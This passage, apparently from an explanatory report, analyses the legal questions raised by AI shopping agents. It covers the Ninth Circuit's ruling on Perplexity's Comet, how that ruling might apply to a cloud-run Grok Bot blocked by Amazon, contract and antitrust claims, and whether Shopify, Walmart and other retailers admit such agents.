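The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supported Perplexity for a different reason. Journalists and researchers often use automated tools to study large websites, for example to test whether housing sites discriminate by race. In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the groups warned that under Amazon's theory, a company could make such research a crime by sending a letter.

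Amazon's reading of the CFAA raises a serious problem for researchers, because a company with something to hide would have every reason to send them a notice barring them from its site. The problem is less relevant to shopping. A court could protect research and still let a shop refuse automated orders, but the CFAA doesn't make that distinction.

The ACLU also argued that a service acting at a user's request "stands in the user's shoes". The case it cited, *Power Ventures*, only partly supports this. The judges accepted that users' permission was enough at first, but held that it was no longer enough after Facebook's letter.

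Musk's companies have been on the other side of a similar dispute. The brief mentions that X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for collecting posts for its research. The 2023 lawsuit included a CFAA claim, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024. The brief also cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of X had been changed, stalled or ended. Over half of those interviewed feared a lawsuit from X. If SpaceX defended Grok Bot by arguing that users should be free to choose their tools, Amazon could cite this history.

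Jake Karr of the Knight First Amendment Institute called the August ruling "a win for user control". He wanted courts to stop stretching computer crime laws to punish tools that automate people's access to their own information. Grok Bot's users could make the same argument about their Amazon order histories.

### Does it matter that Grok Bot runs in the cloud?

Comet and Grok Bot look similar to a customer, but they contact a shop from different places.

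| | Comet | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | On the user's computer | On a cloud computer run by the provider |
| What sends requests to the shop | The user's computer | The provider's cloud computer |
| Where a model chooses the next step | On Perplexity's servers | On the servers of SpaceX or another model supplier |
| Can work while the user's computer is off | No | Yes |

No court has considered how the August ruling applies to this arrangement, so the arguments on both sides are untested.

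Amazon would argue that SpaceX accesses the store. In the Comet case, the judges first asked whether Perplexity's own computers communicated with Amazon's, and found that they did not. But when a Grok Bot user asks for headphones, their phone contacts SpaceX, and a machine in SpaceX's data centre contacts Amazon. This arrangement looks more like *Power Ventures*, and it fits Judge Tung's description of a user handing over a key.

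Grok Bot may also act more independently than Comet. It can continue after the user closes the app, and its terms cover actions it starts on its own. Cooley thinks a more autonomous agent, or one whose maker's servers contact a website directly, could still lead to liability under both laws. WSGR, another law firm, advises makers of agents against connecting their own systems directly to the sites their tools use. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, sees a strong incentive to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices.

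SpaceX would say that the user accesses the store, wherever the browser runs. The court's point that an agent is a tool and not a person doesn't depend on where the tool is. Each Grok Bot user also has a separate virtual machine, which is a bit like renting a computer. Amazon rents out cloud desktops through its WorkSpaces service. If someone opened Walmart's website on one of those, few people would think Amazon had accessed Walmart.

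That comparison works best when the user makes the decisions. A WorkSpaces customer moves the mouse, while Grok Bot's user may give one instruction and leave. But many Comet users did the same, and the Ninth Circuit still treated them as the ones accessing Amazon.

Copyright cases support both sides. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, cites a 2008 case about Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on its servers. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. That reasoning would help SpaceX.

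In 2014, however, the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, which assigned each customer a separate tiny antenna and streamed television programmes to them over the internet. Aereo argued that the customers were operating the equipment, but the Court held that Aereo itself was performing the programmes. Amazon could compare those antennas to Grok Bot's virtual machines. But the decision relied on the history of copyright law, so it might carry little weight in a case about hacking.

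Goldman also mentions *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). RMG provided ticket brokers with software for buying tickets in bulk and, as he understands the facts, sent their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won on several grounds. Grok Bot also sends requests through its provider's addresses, but SpaceX could reply that this is because the bot runs there, not to avoid detection.

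Running the bot in the cloud therefore favours Amazon. It removes the fact that helped Perplexity most, but it doesn't prove that SpaceX, rather than the customer, is accessing the store. Who is accessing it might depend on the task. Someone who tells the bot to buy a particular Lego set from Amazon has clearly decided to visit Amazon. If they ask for the best deal on any website and the bot opens Amazon at 3 a.m., it is harder to describe the visit as theirs.

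Even if a court decided that SpaceX accesses the store, Amazon would still have to show that the access was intentional and unauthorized. A cease-and-desist letter would help, as it did Facebook, but there is no public record of Amazon sending SpaceX one. The location of the lawsuit could also matter, because SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas, where federal courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

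### Computer crime, contract and blocking

Whether an agent breaks anti-hacking law is only one of three separate questions, and Amazon doesn't need to win on all of them.

| Question | Position for Grok Bot |
|---|---|
| Is it a computer crime? | Probably not for an ordinary customer; uncertain for SpaceX |
| Does it break the customer's contract with Amazon? | Probably, if the bot hides that it is an agent or ignores a request to leave |
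| May Amazon block it by technical means? | Almost certainly |

An ordinary customer faces little risk under the CFAA. Goldman raises one possible problem created by the August ruling. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon could in theory accuse the user of exceeding their access by using an agent. But the customer has a valid account and password, and *Van Buren* makes it hard to treat the misuse of permitted access as hacking. Some risk remains because the Supreme Court left open whether limits in a contract can ever count as limits on access.

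### The customer's contract

The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling did not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its "private terms of service". Amazon's rules for agents date from 30 May 2025, according to Kessler. A customer whose Grok Bot visits without identifying itself is probably breaking those rules, even if the customer does not know what information the bot gives Amazon.

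For most people, the realistic penalty is a blocked bot or a closed account. Amazon could sue a customer for breach of contract, but it would have to show what the breach cost. A bot that bought and paid for one $40 kettle would have caused almost no loss.

This contract is harder for Amazon to use against an agent's maker. According to an article from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the rules apply to Amazon's users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not to outside companies such as Perplexity. SpaceX is in the same position unless it has accepted Amazon's terms itself, for example by opening an account to test the bot.

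Amazon could instead accuse SpaceX of interfering with its contracts. It would have to show that SpaceX knew about the agent rules, intentionally led customers to break them and thereby caused harm. In October, Musk responded to the block by telling people to take the bot to other shops, which would help SpaceX. Evidence that SpaceX had designed the bot to look like a human customer would help Amazon.

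WSGR lists two further possibilities:

- **Trespass to chattels** is interference with someone else's property, in this case Amazon's servers. California's highest court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that the owner must show damage to the computers or to how well they work. One bot placing one order wouldn't do that, though Amazon could argue that millions of bots would.
- **Anti-circumvention law** bars people from bypassing technical protections on copyrighted material. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, the judge thought that getting past a CAPTCHA with software probably broke this law. A bot that solved Amazon's CAPTCHAs by itself could raise the same question.

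A website that loses a claim under the federal anti-hacking law, the CFAA, can still win one for breach of contract. The data company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this probably didn't violate the CFAA. Later that year, the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray. But hiQ had agreed to LinkedIn's terms, and SpaceX may not have agreed to Amazon's.

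### Why Amazon can still block the bot

A company sues under the CFAA to get money or a court order against someone who has entered its computers. If the company loses, the defendant still doesn't gain a right to enter. A bookshop might fail to have a personal shopper prosecuted for trespass and could still ask them to leave the next day. The August ruling left Amazon in the same position, because it lifted an order against Perplexity and imposed none on Amazon.

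Amazon's later actions fit this reading. It began to block Muse on 20 September, ten days after the court refused the rehearing, and a user reported the Grok Bot block less than a month later. Amazon didn't need a judge's permission for either block. Rijo's article describes retailers as facing agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar", which is too broad, because a website's owner doesn't need a statute to refuse a connection.

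Courts can order a website to stop blocking someone, but they need a separate legal reason. In the best-known case, a judge ordered LinkedIn in 2017 to remove its technical barriers to hiQ, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order twice. hiQ had argued that LinkedIn was unlawfully interfering with hiQ's customer contracts and that hiQ would go out of business without data from LinkedIn.

SpaceX would struggle to get an order like hiQ's. The profiles in that case were open to anyone, whereas a customer needs an Amazon account to buy or return something. Grok Bot can also shop elsewhere and do office work, so the block is unlikely to threaten SpaceX's survival. hiQ's order was also only temporary, and LinkedIn eventually won.

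Blocking the bot could also strengthen a later lawsuit by Amazon. If SpaceX moved the bot to new internet addresses to get around the block, Amazon could argue that SpaceX, like Power Ventures, knew it wasn't welcome. Sending customers to other shops avoids that risk.

### Has anyone used competition law?

Nobody appears to have brought a competition claim over Amazon's treatment of Grok Bot, Muse or Comet. But in arguing against the injunction, Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

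The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon under antitrust law in 2023, mainly over how it treats the merchants who sell through its site. A finding that Amazon has monopoly power would make an antitrust claim over blocking agents easier to bring, but it wouldn't settle that claim.

American law generally lets even a dominant company choose whom it deals with. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), in which the owner of three ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The Supreme Court ruled against the larger owner, partly because it had ended a profitable arrangement for no good business reason. Amazon seems never to have had an arrangement with SpaceX, and it can cite security as a reason for the block. SpaceX's best evidence would be that Amazon runs a competing assistant, but that alone is rarely enough.

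Competition authorities in Europe have been more willing to intervene. In December 2025, while investigating Meta, Italy's authority ordered the company to suspend rules that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. An agent's maker could seek a similar order against Amazon there. It would have to explain why the reasoning applied to a messaging service that already hosts other companies' chatbots should extend to a shop that has never agreed to let outside agents place orders.

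## Where else can Grok Bot shop, and will Musk build a rival to Amazon?

Grok Bot can probably shop at most other online stores, and those that run on Shopify have the clearest rules for letting it in. Walmart began to admit outside agents in October 2026, but it is unclear whether Grok Bot is one of them. Musk probably won't build a full rival to Amazon. He appears to have announced no plans for one as of early December, and he would need warehouses and a delivery network that his companies don't have. A shopping service that passes orders to other companies' stores would be much easier to build, and SpaceX already has most of the parts.

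### Musk's two replies

On 15 October, the X user whose bot handled Amazon returns complained that Amazon was stopping Grok Bots from placing orders. The user asked whether other people would switch stores for their bots, and appealed to Musk: "Elon, I think it's time for an X Shop?"

According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Floats Amazon Rival After Grok Bots Get Blocked* (2026), Musk first suggested that people send their bots to other retailers. He then quoted the user's post and wrote, "Maybe we should start a competitor to Amazon." 凤凰网 adds that he included a thinking-face emoji, and saw the remark as an offhand idea with no product plan.

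Musk also shared a post by Paul Graham of Y Combinator and commented "Seriously." Graham had argued on 8 October that Amazon's ban on agents gave startups their first real chance to compete with it.

### Shopify's stores

Shopify has more reason than Amazon to welcome agents. It provides the software for other merchants' shops, so it can earn money from an order whether a person or a bot places it.

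On 28 September, Shopify opened the checkout of every shop it hosts to agents working in a shopper's browser. News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026) reports that an agent can edit the delivery details, enter a discount code and submit the order if the shopper agrees. The feature is on by default, and Shopify has documented no way to turn it off. A small shop on Shopify therefore has less control over agents than Amazon has on its own site.

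The new checkout tools use WebMCP, which lets a web page give an agent a list of actions it can take, so the agent doesn't have to find the right button in a screenshot. Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026) lists cloud browsers among those an agent and its user can share, so Grok Bot's cloud computer shouldn't be an obstacle in itself.

It is unclear whether Grok Bot's browser supports WebMCP, but the bot may not need it. In a Shopify benchmark, agents that used the checkout page the way a person does completed 56 of 60 attempts, taking 27.4 seconds each. Agents using WebMCP completed all 60, taking 10.3 seconds each. Four failures are too few to show that WebMCP is more reliable, because two equally reliable methods would differ by that much about 12% of the time. WebMCP is clearly faster, but few shoppers would mind a bot taking 17 seconds longer.

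Two days before Musk's advice, Shopify launched Shop MCP, which gives agents access to a catalogue of more than a billion products. Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents* notes that agent makers no longer need an individual agreement with Shopify, such as the one Meta made for Muse. SpaceX could therefore connect Grok Bot without negotiating a partnership.

The buyer still has to confirm the order. According to Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent*, buyers who haven't signed in to Shop, the company's shopping app, review the order and pay on the merchant's checkout page. If they have signed in, the agent completes the purchase after they confirm the total and choose a payment method. This difference may explain why EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* describes the checkout as opening at the merchant's store, while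 Radar Digital describes payment inside the assistant.

Shop MCP can also pay at stores that don't use Shopify. The customer authorises the purchase in the Shop app, and the agent receives a single-use card, much as it would from Link.

SpaceXSI lists Shop Pay, Shopify's wallet, among the ways Grok Bot can pay, so the bot can evidently buy from Shopify stores. It is unclear whether the bot uses Shop MCP or only the ordinary checkout page.

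Shopify has a separate option for people who connect a personal agent, such as OpenClaw, to their own Shop account. *Using Shop with personal AI agents* allows users to set a weekly, monthly or total budget and let the agent pay without asking. The agent can't see their card details. But Shopify's rules exclude commercial services, as well as background services that use an account when its holder isn't actively directing the agent on their own device. Grok Bot is a commercial product that runs in the cloud, so this option probably isn't meant for it.

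### Walmart and other large retailers

Walmart introduced tools for AI shopping agents on 21 October, six days after Musk told people to shop elsewhere. Customers create an "Agent Profile" and either approve every purchase or let the agent buy up to a spending limit. Walmart keeps the agent's purchases separate from the customer's own orders, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

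eNCA's *Walmart welcomes AI agents as Anthropic launches its own* (2026) reports that Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card. Cardholders normally have to pay for whatever an authorised user buys, so the comparison suggests that Walmart expects customers to pay for their agents' mistakes.

Outside agents connect to Walmart through its Agent Gateway. MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026) says the gateway covers the company's websites and marketplace and has terms of service written for agents. *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026) contrasts the gateway's approval controls and privacy safeguards with Amazon's efforts to keep agents out. A connected agent can't see the customer's shopping history, according to AiSeek's machine-written summary, *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse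 AI agent* (2026). That protects customers' privacy, but it also prevents an agent from looking up which coffee its user bought last time.

It isn't clear that any of this applies to Grok Bot. eNCA says the tools are for agents "such as" Muse, which could include others, but SpaceX would probably have to connect its bot to the gateway first, and there seems to be no announcement that it has. Grok Bot could still try Walmart's ordinary website, though other agents have failed the human-verification checks there.

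Walmart also controls what a connected agent can find. Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, points out that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. An agent looking for the cheapest kettle would find only the cheapest one on Walmart's list. Shopify gives agent makers more freedom by letting them replace its ranking with their own.

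Target and Etsy are harder to assess. The Paypers' *Shopify launches agentic storefronts across major AI platforms* lists them, along with Walmart, as supporters of the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for agent purchases that Shopify developed with Google. But retailers that support the standard can still choose which agents to admit. eBay changed its user agreement in February 2026 to ban agents from buying for users without eBay's permission. If that rule still applies, eBay is a poor alternative to Amazon for Grok Bot.

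| Store | Main condition for agents | Does it admit Grok Bot? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify stores | The buyer confirms the order | Yes, at least through the ordinary checkout |
| Walmart | The customer approves each purchase or sets a spending limit | Unclear; Muse has a connection |
| Target and Etsy | Unclear | Unclear |
| eBay | eBay's permission | Probably not |

### What a customer gives up by leaving Amazon

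Musk's advice didn't help with the returns bot, because another store can't take back something Amazon sold. The user would have to handle existing returns without the bot. For new purchases, the return policy depends on the shop. Shopify warns that an agent accepts the store's policy on the buyer's behalf, and suggests telling the agent to avoid stores that don't take returns.

Prime members would also lose delivery they have already paid for. For example, a kettle that costs $40 on Amazon with free Prime delivery would cost $2.99 more from a shop that charges $36 plus $6.99 for delivery. Some independent shops offer Prime delivery through Amazon's Buy with Prime service, but customers pay through their Amazon account, so the bot might be blocked there too.

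Customers keep their Amazon order history, but the bot can't access it. Someone who wants the same printer cartridge as last year has to look up the model and tell the bot. For a longer list, they could ask Amazon for a copy of their data and give the bot the relevant part.

Musk's claim that other shops have lower prices is doubtful as a general rule. Profitero, which tracks online prices, has repeatedly found Amazon cheaper on average than other large American retailers. The FTC also alleges in its antitrust lawsuit that Amazon penalises merchants who charge less elsewhere, which would discourage them from offering lower prices on their own sites. But a given product may still be cheaper elsewhere, and a bot can compare many shops quickly, although the block prevents it from checking Amazon's price.

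### Graham's case for a challenger

webindia123's *Paul Graham says Amazons AI agent restrictions could open door* (2026) quotes Graham's posts. His argument has four steps:

1. People will want agents to buy things for them.
2. They won't want to use an agent supplied by Amazon.
3. Amazon bans other agents.
4. Shoppers will therefore want another store, which a startup could build.

Stripe reported growth in agent purchases for Black Friday, which gives the first step some support, though agents still handle a small share of shopping. The second step is less certain because so many people have used Amazon's own assistant.

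The argument also depends on the ban lasting. Amazon hasn't ruled out working with outside agents and could lift its ban quickly if it started to lose many customers, while a new competitor might need years to build its warehouses.

The last step is the weakest because shoppers who leave Amazon don't need a new store. Walmart and the shops that use Shopify already sell the goods and are trying to attract agents. Amazon's ban may create an opening, but these established competitors are well placed to take it.

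Graham later extended the argument to any business that bans agents, reasoning that a ban shows customers want to use them. A ban does suggest some demand, but not necessarily enough to support a competitor. JPMorgan Chase, for example, blocks agents from customers' accounts, but few people would switch banks for that reason alone.

Graham's argument about shopping habits is better. Many people go straight to Amazon without considering another shop, which makes it hard for a new store to attract them. But someone who asks a bot to buy batteries may not care which store they come from. SpaceX makes the bot, so it could send orders to its own store from the first day.

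### A full retailer or a shopping layer?

International Business Times notes that a full competitor to Amazon would need merchants, warehouses, delivery and customers. Independent merchants account for about 60% of the items sold in Amazon's store. They would have little reason to put much effort into a new store until it had many shoppers, who would have little reason to use it until it had many products. Grok Bot could bring some of the first customers, though many of its 800,000 paid weekly users may use it only for work.

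Delivery would be even harder. Amazon spent about $96 billion on shipping in 2024, roughly three times the annual revenue of SpaceX's AI division at its latest quarterly rate. A new store could start much smaller and use carriers such as UPS, but it would struggle to match Amazon's speed and cost.

Jet.com, a startup founded to compete with Amazon, shows how hard that can be even with plenty of money. It opened in 2015, and Walmart agreed to buy it for about $3.3 billion the next year but closed the site in 2020.

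SpaceX could avoid most of these costs with a shopping layer, a service that finds products in other companies' stores and places the orders there. A marketplace would fall somewhere in between. TikTok Shop, for example, opened in the US in 2023 and relies mainly on independent sellers.

| | Full retailer | Marketplace | Shopping layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Buys its own stock | Recruits sellers | Searches existing stores |
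| Delivery | Runs or hires a network | Usually left to sellers | Left to the stores |
| Returns | Handles them itself | Sets rules for sellers | Left to the stores |
| Income | Profit on goods | Fees from sellers | Commission or subscriptions |

Musk could realistically open an "X Shop" as a shopping layer. SpaceX already has the agent, a social network where people could discover products, and the payment service X Money. Shop MCP could supply the catalogue, and Shopify offers agent makers commission on sales. Shopify (2026) reports that AI searches using its catalogue lead to purchases twice as often as those using data scraped from websites.

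Such a shop would be less convenient than Amazon in some ways. Shop MCP creates a separate checkout for each merchant, so five products from five shops would require five checkouts and probably come in five parcels. Other companies' agents can use the same catalogue, so an X Shop would need something else to distinguish it from Muse.

Commission would also give SpaceX a reason to favour the shops that pay it. At an illustrative rate of 5%, SpaceX would earn $12 on a $240 order. That would help cover the cost of running the bot, but the customer might miss a cheaper offer from a shop that paid no commission. EconoTimes adds that agent makers could eventually earn money from promoted placements too. Customers would then have the same reason to distrust Grok Bot's recommendations as Amazon's sponsored results.

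### What Musk has done since

Musk has continued to promote Grok Bot's shopping features, announcing on 1 November that it could research and buy gifts. He doesn't seem to have announced a store of his own.

International Business Times reported that, by 21 November, Musk had announced no company, product, launch date or formal plan for a rival to Amazon. X users had suggested names including "Grokazon", but he hadn't endorsed any. An X-branded online store already exists, but it sells only clothing and other merchandise for X and xAI.

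There seems to have been no further announcement by early December. SpaceX's most visible step has been to let Grok Bot pay with Shop Pay, which makes it easier for customers to buy from existing stores and doesn't require SpaceX to open its own.
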